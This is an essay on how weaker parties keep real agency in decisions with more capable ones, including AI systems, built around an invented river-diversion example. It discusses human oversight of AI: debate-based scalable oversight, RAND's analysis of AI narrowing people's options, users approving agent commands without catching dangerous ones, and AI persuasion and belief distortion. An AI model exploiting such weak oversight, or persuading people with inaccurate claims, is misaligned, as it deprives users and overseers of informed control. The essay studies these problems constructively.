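# Preserving the agency of less capable participants in decisions made with more capable ones

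## What it means for a less capable party to have agency

Many decisions bind people who plan, predict and act less well than others taking part. A patient signs a consent form that a surgeon wrote, a worker agrees to terms that an employer drafted, and a person clicks "approve" on an action that an AI system picked. All three have some right to decide, but they can exercise it without affecting what happens. Economists, political theorists and town planners have long asked how such people might keep a real part in the decision, and the question now also arises with AI systems that advise people and act for them.

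Call the participant with more ability to plan, predict and act in the decision at hand the stronger party, and the one with less the weaker party. The labels belong to the decision and can swap: a surgeon is the weaker party when she takes her car to a mechanic. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, a set of tests for AI assistants, define human agency as a person's capacity to shape the future willfully by acting. That works well enough for someone acting alone. Once somebody else in the decision plans better, what a person can shape depends on what the other one does, and the definition needs more parts. (Whether the weaker party ought to have a say at all, when the stronger might choose better, is a separate question.)

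### Two kinds of gap

The parties to a decision can differ in what they can work out and carry out (a capability asymmetry) or in what they know and can verify (an epistemic asymmetry). The two look alike to the weaker party, since either one leaves it unable to tell whether a proposal is any good. A rough way to distinguish them is to give the weaker party all the relevant information and a free month to study it. If it then judges the proposal as well as the stronger party does, it lacked only knowledge.

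An employer might propose a pay cut to save a plant after seeing an order book that its workers haven't seen. Order books are not hard to read, so a union with the right to inspect this one could remove most of the difference in knowledge in an afternoon. The two sides would still differ in what they can carry out, because the employer can usually replace one worker more easily than that worker can replace the job.

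A patient facing a surgeon has both an epistemic gap and a capability gap. The patient may not know how many of the surgeon's last hundred patients needed a second operation, but could use that number if the hospital published it. The patient may also have a copy of the scan but see only grey shapes. With an AI system, the capability gap can be the larger problem, because someone might receive every document behind a recommendation, and all the working, and still be unable to follow it in the time available. A capability gap also creates epistemic gaps, since a party that can't follow the working can't verify the result.

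The less capable party can also know things that the more capable party does not. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) describes planners in Denver who assumed that poor residents needed "consumer education" because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave them credit and cashed their pay cheques. The planners dropped the classes and agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

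Researchers who study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves have to create the capability gap deliberately, and they can easily create the wrong kind. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) defines capability asymmetry through accuracy. A more capable party is more likely to answer correctly unaided, and the judge is less capable than the better of two advisers or, in a stronger version, than both. This definition is simple, but a capable judge who lacked the relevant information would also have low accuracy.

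A remedy for a gap in information may not work for a gap in capability. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Goodman and Shah, 2024), two strong language models argued for opposite answers before a weaker model acting as judge. On reading tasks where the debaters had information the judge lacked, the judge answered more accurately with debate than alone. On tasks without that information gap, the results were mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), a more capable model argued without privileged access to the answers. Human judges improved from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent correct, while weaker language models in most settings made no comparable gain. The humans were non-experts answering questions on unfamiliar science, so part of what they lacked was probably knowledge.

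### Influence

Suppose the patient had wanted something else. Would the surgeon have done something else? Influence, in the sense that matters here, is how much the outcome would change if the weaker party's informed preference were different and all else stayed the same. Where preference and outcome lie on one scale, such as a price or a percentage, a simple ratio expresses it:

influence = change in the outcome ÷ change in the informed preference

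Zero means that the outcome ignores the preference, and one means that it follows point for point.

An informed preference is what the party would want if it knew the decision-relevant consequences, meaning the effects of an option that would change its choice. If preferences didn't have to be informed, a stronger party could talk the weaker one into a preference, satisfy it, and achieve a perfect ratio.

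Political theorists have long treated power as a matter of degree. Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, defined it as a relation between people and used the definition to rank United States senators by their power over legislation. The philosopher Brian Barry also considered what would have happened anyway. According to *power and luck* (2012), he defined a person's luck as how likely they are to get what they want if they do nothing, and their decisiveness as how much trying adds to that likelihood. A tenant whose landlord happens to like the same colour of paint is lucky in this sense. For Barry, people have more power the more opposition they can overcome, which suggests looking for influence where the parties disagree.

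A less capable party can get everything it wants and still lack agency. Suppose an AI system predicts exactly what its users would want on reflection and delivers it without their doing anything. *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* ties power over an outcome to what an agent can voluntarily determine, and by that standard these users have very little. They are also subject to what political philosophers call domination, because another party has a power to interfere with them that they cannot control, whether or not it ever uses that power. Agency therefore requires influence that a party exercises through some acts of its own.

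### The stages of a decision

A participant can lose influence at any stage of a decision. Before the parties choose, someone has to set the agenda (which fixes the question and the deadline), inform the participants and form the options. Afterwards, someone has to carry out the choice and review the result. Arnstein's cases, from American federal programmes against urban poverty in the 1960s, include a failure at each of these stages.

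Setting the agenda requires knowing what one can ask for. Repeated surveys found that mothers in poor neighbourhoods most wanted small playgrounds for young children, but most of the mothers answered without knowing their options. Arnstein suggests that they might have ranked playgrounds much lower if they had known that free prepaid health insurance was possible.

An example of informing comes from Providence, Rhode Island, where black representatives objected that a plan put four playgrounds for small children in the white district and two in the black one. An official replied at length about costs per square foot. Most residents clearly could not follow him, but they endorsed the plan. Federal observers could see that fairer options existed within the budget.

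Agency includes helping to form the options. In New Haven, officials presented a grant proposal that residents had played no part in writing, then called for a show of hands on each component, such as a health clinic. Residents could support a component or not, but they had no rival proposal to vote for.

Losing agenda control, the power over which options come up for decision, is the loss of agency that is hardest for the people affected to see. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a study for the research institute RAND, describe three ways in which AI systems could reduce people's collective say: fewer humans may hold deciding roles, AI systems may join the groups that decide, or AI systems may shape which alternatives reach the humans. They track the first two by asking which coalitions are decisive, meaning able to settle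 a matter by agreeing. But humans can remain decisive over every option on a list that an AI system writes. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux points out that people would not know about the options an AI system had left out, and that the loss might even feel like a convenience.

Failures at the later stages are easier to see. At the choosing stage, officials put a few hand-picked poor residents on a board where the established members held the majority. At the carrying-out stage, residents signed for a centre that would bring doctors and welfare workers together in one building. The centre that opened only referred them to the same queues at the old agencies across town, which now refused to see anyone without a referral slip from the centre. At the review stage, a father in Pennsylvania complained to a local board after a hospital doctor sent his sick baby home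 and the baby died. The board invited him to child care classes instead of investigating the hospital.

### Formal and real authority

Economists have a precise account of how someone can hold the right to decide yet control very little. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. In their model, a principal, such as a board of directors, holds the right to decide, and an agent, such as the management, looks for projects. At first neither knows which projects are good. Each can spend effort to learn all the payoffs, and the principal succeeds with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*. The principal gains *B* from her own favourite project and, on average, α*B* from the agent's favourite, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests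 agree. Doing nothing pays zero, and some projects are bad enough that choosing one without knowing the payoffs is worse than doing nothing.

When the principal knows the payoffs, she takes her own favourite. When she doesn't and the agent does, she approves whatever he recommends, because α*B* beats zero. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, she can expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

If, for illustration, *E* = 0.1, *e* = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the principal gets 0.1*B* from the cases she understands and 0.405*B* from approving proposals she doesn't understand. Refusing those proposals would leave her with only the 0.1*B*, so she is right to approve them. The agent's choice then prevails in 81 cases out of 100 and hers in 10, though neither of them is lazy or dishonest. In the other nine, neither knows anything and nothing happens. Aghion and Tirole add that overload and urgency make things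 worse, since a principal with too many proposals or too little time learns less about each.

The model fits a difference in knowledge better than a difference in capability. Its principal can always raise her chance of understanding by trying harder, but a patient does not become a surgeon by reading more. If *E* is zero, her payoff shrinks to *e*α*B*, so everything she gets depends on the agent's diligence and on how far his interests match hers. Blind approval also makes sense only if she has a fair idea of α, which a weaker party often lacks.

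In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole describe a case in which the uninformed party has some bargaining power. If one project would leave her worse off than no project, and the agent can show her evidence she is able to check, she can refuse to approve any project until he rules out the harmful one. She still doesn't choose among the rest, but she can use her refusal to get information from him.

Some programmers are in a position close to that of the overloaded principal. Claude Code, a software agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user's permission before it runs a command, which gives the user formal authority over each step. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests. To test whether users catch dangerous commands, the company ran a study with 1,053 paid testers in which one request per session showed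 a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6 per cent of the time. The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The exact percentages deserve some caution, because the testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at stake, and Anthropic published the numbers to justify replacing the requests with an automated check.

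The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. The contrast with single commands is what one would expect if people use their authority when they can understand what they are approving, though plans may simply be wrong more often.

### Consultation, approval and satisfaction

The record of a single decision cannot show whether a participant influenced it, because that depends on what would have been decided if the participant had wanted something different. Experimenters can test this by varying what people want and observing the outcome. Organisations more often cite something they can count as evidence of influence.

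Arnstein's ladder is the classic criticism of participation without power. Arnstein had advised the United States housing department on citizen participation, and she sorted what she had seen into eight rungs. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, are non-participation; informing, consultation and placation are tokenism; and partnership, delegated power and citizen control are citizen power. Consultation ranks low because it "offers no assurance" that anyone will take people's views into account. It worked in Denver, but the planners there could have thanked the residents and continued the classes anyway, and the attendance records would have been the same.

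Arnstein concedes that a ladder of real-world participation might have 150 rungs with blurred boundaries. The ladder has a bigger problem when one side is far more capable, because it mostly tracks who holds the seats and the votes. It would put Aghion and Tirole's principal on the top rung because she has the formal right to decide, even though she approves what the agent proposes.

Approval is ambiguous in a different way. A user who approves everything may have stopped reading, or the agent may have learned what the user rejects and stopped proposing it, in which case the user has a great deal of control without having to intervene. Aghion and Tirole raise this problem about counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, and it applies equally to Boudreaux's suggestion of tracking how often humans override AI recommendations. A falling override rate is a good reason to look closer,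 but it is weak evidence that users have lost control.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined users' ratings of conversations with the AI assistant Claude. Conversations that classifiers flagged as at risk of distorting a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. Ratings were also above the baseline where the transcript showed that a user had adopted a false belief. People who do not know they have been misled have no reason to give a lower rating for it. Ratings were well below the baseline where users had acted against their own values or judgment, often with signs of regret. The data come only from people who chose to leave a rating, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply.

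### The valley example

In an invented example, farmers in a valley share a river with a water authority. The authority's planning system forecasts flows, crops and demand far better than the farmers can, and it proposes what percentage of the river to divert. The current figure is 20%. The farmers want 40%, which would give them more irrigation and leave enough water in the river bed to refill their wells. The authority wants 80% because it has towns to supply. Each side's loss is the distance between the resulting percentage and its ideal.

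| Percentage diverted | Farmers' loss | Authority's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (present level) | 20 | 60 |
| 40 (farmers' ideal) | 0 | 40 |
| 80 (authority's ideal) | 40 | 0 |

The case treats the farmers as one party and takes 40 as their informed preference, the figure they would name if they knew what each level would do to their land. Real farmers may disagree with each other, and their informed preference may be harder to determine. The case does not specify who may propose a figure, who must agree to it, or what happens if the farmers say no. The fallback if they refuse might be the present 20, or the authority might be free to go ahead regardless. The farmers' influence is how far the final figure would move if their informed preference were, say, 30 instead of 40.

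### Four abilities

For the farmers to move that figure by their own acts, they need to be able to do four things.

They have to *understand* the consequences that would change their choice. They need to know whether a given level would dry out their wells in August, but they don't need to know the hydrology. Without that understanding, they may vote for a plan that ruins them or block one that would have helped them, and their votes reflect someone else's understanding of the valley, as the votes in Providence did.

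The farmers have to be able to test what the authority tells them. They can do this if the authority makes bounded predictions, which have a stated scope, a deadline and a check that the farmers can apply. For example, it might predict that at 30 per cent, the water in the lower well will stand above a particular mark on the first of September. If the farmers can't test anything, their understanding depends entirely on the authority's honesty and the system's accuracy, and they can't judge either.

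The less capable party has to be able to propose options. Farmers who can only answer yes or no are choosing from the authority's list, however well they understand it, and cannot vote for an option that isn't on it.

The less capable party must also be able to *refuse* effectively, which means that refusing stops or changes the plan without harming them more than they can bear. A worker who would lose their house by turning down new terms has only a formal right to refuse. If the farmers can't refuse effectively, the authority can listen politely to their questions, test results and counter-proposals and still divert 80 per cent.

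None of these does much alone. Farmers who have a veto but understand nothing can keep the river at 20, even when both sides would do better at 40. If farmers can refuse but can't propose, they can only choose between the fallback and whatever number the authority proposes.

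## Understanding the consequences that bear on the choice

The farmers in the valley need to know only the consequences of the authority's plan that bear on their choice. A party understands an option well enough if learning the remaining facts about it would not change what the party chooses. Someone can pass this test while knowing almost nothing about the option, although missing even one fact can be enough to fail.

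Suppose the authority asks the farmers to accept 80 per cent. Their loss would rise from 20 points at the present level to 40, leaving them 20 points worse off. Suppose also that this change combines four effects. The farmers would gain 30 points from more irrigation. They would lose 2 points because building the canal would close the valley road for a season, 3 from the electricity bills for the pumps, and 45 because the lower wells would run dry in August. At first the farmers know only about the irrigation.

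| What else the farmers learn | How 80 compares with the present 20 | Their vote |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 points better | Accept |
| The road closure | 28 points better | Accept |
| The electricity bills | 27 points better | Accept |
| The dry wells | 15 points worse | Refuse |
| All three | 20 points worse | Refuse |

Only the effect on the wells would change how the farmers vote, so the authority could hold public meetings about the road and the bills, answer every question honestly, and still get the farmers to accept a plan that harms them.

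Facts can also matter in combination. If the road closure and the bills each subtracted 16 points, neither alone would outweigh the irrigation, but the two together would.

Nor do the farmers need exact forecasts. Say they know about the road and the bills, so that the plan looks 25 points better, but are unsure about the wells. A probability *p* of dry wells costs them 45*p* on average, which exceeds 25 once *p* passes about 56 per cent. They need to know which side of 56 the probability is on, and whether it is 70 or 90 makes no difference to the vote. (A family that one dry August would bankrupt might refuse at 10 per cent, because an average is a poor guide to a loss you can't survive.)

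The more capable participant can't list the decision-relevant consequences alone, because which ones matter depends on what the people affected care about and can bear. It also depends on the alternatives. A road closure that doesn't matter when the options differ greatly might decide the choice between two similar canals.

### The legal standard for patients

Medical law in Ontario, Canada, comes fairly close to this definition. Under the province's *Health Care Consent Act* (1996), a person is capable of deciding about a treatment if they can understand the relevant information and appreciate the foreseeable consequences of deciding or not deciding. The Act presumes that patients are capable, and a doctor needs reasonable grounds to believe otherwise. Patients don't have to understand physiology or choose well. In *Starson v. Swayze* (2003), a majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held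 that a man could refuse anti-psychotic drugs even if doing so was against his interests.

This test concerns ability, and a patient can pass it without having been told the risks, so a separate rule covers information. Before the patient consents, the doctor must tell them what a reasonable person in the same circumstances would need to know about the treatment, its expected benefits, and its material risks and side effects. The doctor must also explain the alternatives and the likely result of having no treatment, which is the patient's fallback.

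A reasonable person may not share a particular patient's concerns. A small risk of a tremor in one hand would hardly affect most people's choice, but it could decide a violinist's. The Act partly covers her by entitling her to answers to her own questions on these matters, but she still has to know that there is something to ask about.

The Act also lets the practitioner who proposes a treatment form the opinion on whether the patient is capable of refusing it. That would be an alarming power if it were final. A patient whom a practitioner finds incapable can apply to a tribunal, the Consent and Capacity Board, and appeal from there to a court. (Some people who can't meet the standard alone can meet it with a helper, an arrangement known as supported decision-making.)

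### When talk conveys little

A doctor's explanation is useful partly because doctor and patient mostly want the same thing. When two parties want different things, the more capable one may be unable to inform the other just by talking, even if both would gain from it.

Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that have no direct effect on the speaker's payoff and that the listener can't verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who advises a receiver, whose action then affects them both. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture works through the standard simple version. The truth is a number *t*, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the sender knows it. The receiver chooses a number *y* and wants it to match *t*, so she loses (*y* − *t*)². The sender wants *y* to exceed *t* by a fixed amount *b*, his bias, which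 they both know, so he loses (*y* − *t* − *b*)².

The sender can't credibly report *t* exactly. If the receiver believed such reports, the sender would do better by reporting *t* + *b*, and since she can foresee this, she would stop believing him. But he can credibly report which of several intervals contains *t*. The receiver then chooses the middle of that interval.

For this to work, a sender who finds the truth exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two messages. Let the interval below the boundary have length *L* and the one above it length *U*. The receiver will choose either *t* − *L*/2 or *t* + *U*/2, and the sender is indifferent only if his own ideal lies halfway between them:

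*t* + *b* = *t* + (*U* − *L*)/4, so *U* − *L* = 4*b*.

Each interval has to be longer than the one below it by four times the bias. With a bias of 0.05, each is 0.2 longer than the last. Three intervals fit between 0 and 1, with cut-offs at about 0.13 and 0.47, but a fourth doesn't, because even if the lowest had no length, the others would need 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, or 1.2 in total. With a bias of 0.2, only two intervals fit, and the cut-off is at 0.1. At 0.25 or more, there is no room for a second interval, and the receiver learns nothing.

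In the valley, the authority wants 80 and the farmers' informed preference is 40, a gap of 0.4 on this scale. Suppose the farmers had to choose the level, thought any level equally likely to be best for them, and knew that the authority always wanted 40 points more than was best for them. Then nothing it told them would be useful, and they might as well choose 50 whatever it said. Improving the planning system's forecasts wouldn't change this if the bias stayed the same.

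When some communication is possible, the sender conveys more by arguing against his own interest. With a bias of 0.05, a report of "low" narrows the truth to a range of 0.13, while "high" leaves a range of 0.53. This fits how people usually give more weight to a salesman who recommends the cheaper model.

These limits apply to a single message that arrives as sent. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) shows that for almost every level of bias, a small chance of garbling the message can make both sides better off on average. The paper traces the idea to an example by the economist Roger Myerson, in which the sender uses a carrier pigeon that arrives half the time, and sends it in only one of two situations. If the pigeon arrives, the receiver knows which situation it is. If it doesn't, she can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent, and the sender may be willing to write only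 because of that doubt. I wouldn't rely on this in a farmers' meeting, because the receiver has to draw all the right inferences, and a weaker party is by definition worse at that.

The model also assumes that the receiver knows the sender's bias and reasons perfectly. In practice, the weaker party may not know how far the other side's interests differ from its own, or how to correct for the difference. It may then believe what it hears and end up worse off than if it had learned nothing.

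### What disclosure can and cannot force out

Documents can convey more than talk if the stronger party can withhold them but can't falsify them. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Grossman and Milgrom each made this assumption in 1981 papers. For example, suppose the authority has a survey showing how far the water level in the wells will fall under its plan. The fall might be 0, 1, 2 or 3 metres, all equally likely. The authority wants the farmers to expect a small fall, and it can either publish the survey or say nothing.

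If the farmers took silence to mean the average, 1.5 metres, an authority whose survey showed 0 or 1 would publish it. The farmers would then take silence to mean 2 or 3 metres, so an authority whose survey showed 2 would publish as well, leaving silence to mean 3. Economists call this unravelling. In the ideal case, a ban on false documents is enough to get every fact disclosed, as long as the farmers assume the worst when the authority is silent.

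Farmers who don't know that a survey exists can't draw that conclusion, since the authority may be silent because it has nothing to publish. Others may be too trusting to draw it. A legal duty to publish helps in both cases, but not when farmers receive the survey and can't read it.

A duty to publish also covers only what the stronger party has chosen to find out. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor must by law report everything he finds, but he decides which tests to run and which witnesses to call.

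Suppose that 30 out of 100 defendants are guilty. The prosecutor's best investigation points to guilt for all 30 of them and for 30 of the 70 innocent defendants. When the judge sees that result, the chance of guilt is one half. She is then indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and by assumption she convicts. She therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants, even though she knows that only 30 per cent are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

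The judge gains nothing from this evidence. Without an investigation, she would acquit everyone and be right in 70 of 100 cases. With one, she is right about the 40 defendants she acquits and 30 of the 60 she convicts, which is also 70. This happens even though the prosecutor doesn't lie or hide anything, and the judge understands every result.

The prosecutor has to commit to an investigation before he knows how it will turn out, but the example also applies without that condition. Kamenica (2019) notes that the outcomes are the same if the sender publicly chooses how much to learn and afterwards decides which verifiable findings to reveal. In the valley, an authority that must publish every measurement can still decide which wells to measure and in which month. The farmers would be better protected if they, or somebody neutral, could choose some of the measurements.

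Laws often require advisers to disclose their conflicts of interest so that the people they advise can allow for the bias, but disclosure may also increase the bias. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested the effect of disclosure by asking people to guess the value of the coins in a jar, with advice from others who had a better view of it. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were higher. Disclosing this led the guessers to discount the advice, but it also led the advisers to exaggerate more, and the discount was too small to make up for the exaggeration. A person told only that an adviser is biased still doesn't know how much to discount the advice.

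### Decision aids

Better explanations help when they are written to inform. A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that sets out the decision, gives evidence on the benefits and harms of each option, and helps patients work out how much those benefits and harms matter to them. The Cochrane review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024) pooled 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants, covering 71 decisions. The trials compared aids with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing.

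| Outcome | Effect of decision aids compared with usual care | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher | 107 |
| Accurate perception of risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 |
| Choice that fits the patient's informed values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely | 21 |
| Conflict from feeling uninformed | 10.0 points lower | 58 |
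| Regret about the decision | No difference | 22 |

The match between choices and informed values comes closest to what sufficient understanding requires, because it concerns whether the facts affected the choice. Twelve points of knowledge could consist entirely of facts like the road closure. But the evidence on this match is weaker, with the reviewers rating their certainty as moderate, compared with high for knowledge and risk perception.

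The finding on regret is harder to interpret. The aids may have made little difference to how well things turned out, or patients who chose badly may not regret it because they never see what would have happened under the other option.

Using a decision aid during a consultation added about a minute and a half to its length, and using one beforehand made no detectable difference. This evidence doesn't show what would happen if the author of the aid had a stake in the choice. An authority could, for example, produce a well-made aid that covers the river but omits the wells.

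### AI systems that explain and persuade

An AI system can explain a plan to each farmer separately, at any hour, and answer every question. The same ability makes it persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In most of the experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or AI persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a human or an AI.

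Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did. The AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, and canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised them by about 7 pence.

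The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they give. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held an AI to human length and speed, the checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had had extra coaching. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises earlier large experiments in which factual richness mattered more than tailoring the message to the person or using a bigger model, though it also cites a study in which tailoring helped a good deal.

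What makes AI systems persuasive is close to what one would want from a good explanation, and some of the people they persuaded may simply have learned something. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated as accurate ones with both persuasion and people's feeling that they had learned a lot. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Feeling informed is therefore a doubtful measure of understanding when nobody has checked the information.

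One crude safeguard would be to limit how much the stronger party's system may write, and how fast, though people who talked to the slower AI also felt that they had learned less. Another would be to let some time pass before the vote. A farmer who signed on the afternoon of the conversation would have decided under the AI systems' full effect of 12.9 points, which had shrunk to 1.9 points five to ten months later.

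It isn't clear how far these numbers apply to the valley. The participants were strangers to their persuaders and had little at stake, whereas the farmers know the river and could lose their livelihoods. But the AI systems' advantage over humans was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue, and most people know very little about a plan from a far more capable system.

### What a comprehension check can detect

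Asking people whether they understand is a weak check, since they can only report whether they feel that they do. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, argue that this feeling is especially unreliable with AI systems. A radiologist can see when a patient has moved during an MRI scan and knows the image will be poor. AI systems seldom show such signs of failure, so their users can feel certain when they shouldn't.

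Teach-back, a method from medicine, tests understanding by having patients explain in their own words what a treatment involves and what may follow from it. The clinician corrects any mistakes and asks again. In the valley, a farmer might have to explain what happens to the lower wells at 80 per cent and what happens if the farmers refuse. Her answers can show that she missed a consequence, has the direction of an effect wrong, or doesn't know the fallback. She should answer without help from an AI assistant. Buijsman and colleagues cite a study in which students gave good feedback on one another's work with an AI tool and noticeably worse feedback once it was taken away.

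People can repeat a consequence without using it to decide. The definition of sufficient understanding suggests asking them a harder question, which is what would have to be true for them to vote the other way. A farmer who answers "if my well ran dry" has named a consequence that bears on her decision, and the authority knows which forecast she needs. If she can't name anything, she may have excellent reasons for her vote, or she may be going along with a long and fluent explanation. Her failure to answer doesn't show which, but it is a reason to go back over the plan with her.

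A test of understanding can't detect an omission from the explanation if the test leaves out the same thing. If the authority writes both the explanation and the answer key, a farmer can get full marks without ever hearing about the wells. The list of consequences therefore has to come partly from someone else, such as the farmers themselves or an opposing expert. The test can't detect a false forecast either. If the authority wrongly predicts that the wells won't run dry, a farmer can pass by repeating the mistake.

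## Testing limited predictions before relying on larger ones

The farmers can check a forecast by looking at the water level in a well, even though they can't rerun the authority's planning system. The authority's first bounded prediction might be that, if 25 per cent of the river is diverted and August rainfall is within the range of the last thirty years, there is an 80 per cent chance that the water in the lower well will be above a red mark at noon on 1 September. The diversion level and rainfall range are the scope of that prediction.

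The authority hands over a batch of these predictions before the season starts, and someone it can't put pressure on keeps the record. In September the farmers read the marks and score the results against a standard that both sides agreed beforehand. If the record meets the standard, the farmers let the diversion rise from 20 to 25 per cent, and the authority issues new predictions for the next step. If it doesn't, the river stays at 20. (Whether a good record would give the authority any right to decide is a separate question.)

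As with published measurements, the farmers should choose most of the wells and dates themselves. The predictions must also concern the future, because even a perfect "forecast" of last summer's wells would show little about how well the system predicts. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of published comparisons, advises against trusting claims that AI models beat top human forecasters on questions whose answers were already known, because information about the answers often leaks into the system.

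The stated scope matters most when conditions change. AI systems become less reliable on inputs unlike their training data, and Buijsman and colleagues point out that users who get no warning must rely on general claims about accuracy. If this August is the driest in a century, the farmers can at least see from the stated scope that the system's record no longer covers their conditions.

### Scoring the forecasts

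One dry well doesn't refute an 80 per cent forecast, because the authority gave that outcome a one-in-five chance. The farmers have to look at many forecasts together. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 80 per cent happen about 80 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. In their survey of the field, *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on political pundits who were very poorly calibrated. Optimists gave rosy scenarios a probability of 65 per cent, but only 15 per cent came true, while pessimists gave bleak ones 70 per cent and only 12 per cent came true.

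Calibration alone is a weak standard. The Brier score also reflects how strongly a forecaster commits to an answer. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and answering 50 per cent every time always gives 0.25.

Suppose three forecasters each predict whether the level in each of ten wells will stay above its mark. It does in four of the five upper wells and one of the five lower wells.

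| Forecaster | Upper wells | Lower wells | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 20% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Vague | 50% | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Overconfident | 100% | 0% | No | 0.20 |

The vague forecaster is perfectly calibrated because five of the ten wells held, but farmers couldn't use the forecasts to decide which well to deepen. The overconfident forecaster is more useful to them, despite being badly calibrated.

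The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* and announces *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²,

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Someone who believes 80 per cent and announces 80 can expect 0.16, while announcing 100 raises that to 0.20. This holds only for a forecaster who cares about the score. An authority that wants the river may happily accept a worse score in exchange for a yes.

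The farmers also can't tell from a single score how good the predictions are. The best achievable score depends on how predictable the wells are, which the farmers don't know, so 0.16 could be excellent or poor. Foster and Vohra make this general point about scoring rules of this kind, and recommend using them to compare forecasters with each other.

### How much a clean record shows

Sometimes the farmers care less about probabilities than about whether the authority ever gets a safety claim wrong. Suppose it announces twenty times that a particular well will hold, and is right each time. An authority that is right only 90 per cent of the time would have a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, of producing the same record, so the record doesn't establish near-perfect reliability.

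To rule out a given failure rate with 95 per cent confidence, the farmers need enough trials without a failure that a system with that failure rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. For a failure rate of 5 per cent, they need 59 trials, because 59 is the smallest *n* for which 0.95ⁿ is below 0.05.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
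| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the failure rate. A single failure along the way raises the 59 to 93.

At one forecast a year, 59 trials would take 59 years, so the farmers should ask for weekly predictions. They can't get 59 trials by checking 59 wells on the same day, because the calculation only holds if the trials are independent. The wells rise and fall with the same river, so 59 of them in one wet summer may provide little more evidence than a single trial.

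Rare disasters are the hardest failures to catch by testing limited predictions. Foster and Vohra describe fund managers who use derivatives to produce steady returns while hiding a small chance of an enormous loss. A fund with a 5 per cent chance of collapse each year has a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten years, and during that time it may look better than an honest fund. A diversion plan that fails only in a severe drought would have the same kind of record.

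### Passing a test without knowing anything

A system might pass a test of its limited predictions by luck. Foster and Vohra published a theorem in 1998 showing that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be sure of passing a calibration test in the long run, whatever the weather does.

The proof treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who picks the weather and wants to ruin the forecaster's record. If the opponent had to reveal a method first, even a random one, the forecaster could work out each day's chance of rain, announce it to the nearest per cent or so, and be nearly calibrated. The minimax theorem, a result about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, implies that the forecaster can do as well moving first if he can randomise. So some random rule, using only past results and past forecasts, is nearly calibrated whatever the weather. The forecaster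 needs the randomness because an opponent who could predict his forecasts could send rain whenever the forecast was below 50 per cent and sun whenever it wasn't.

Alvaro Sandroni extended this far beyond calibration in 2003. He showed that if a test reaches a verdict after a fixed number of periods and almost always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, whatever those are, then an ignorant forecaster can pass it just as reliably by using a suitable random rule. Later work, including a 2008 paper by Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni, covers tests with no fixed end, as long as they use only the forecasts made along the way and the events that followed.

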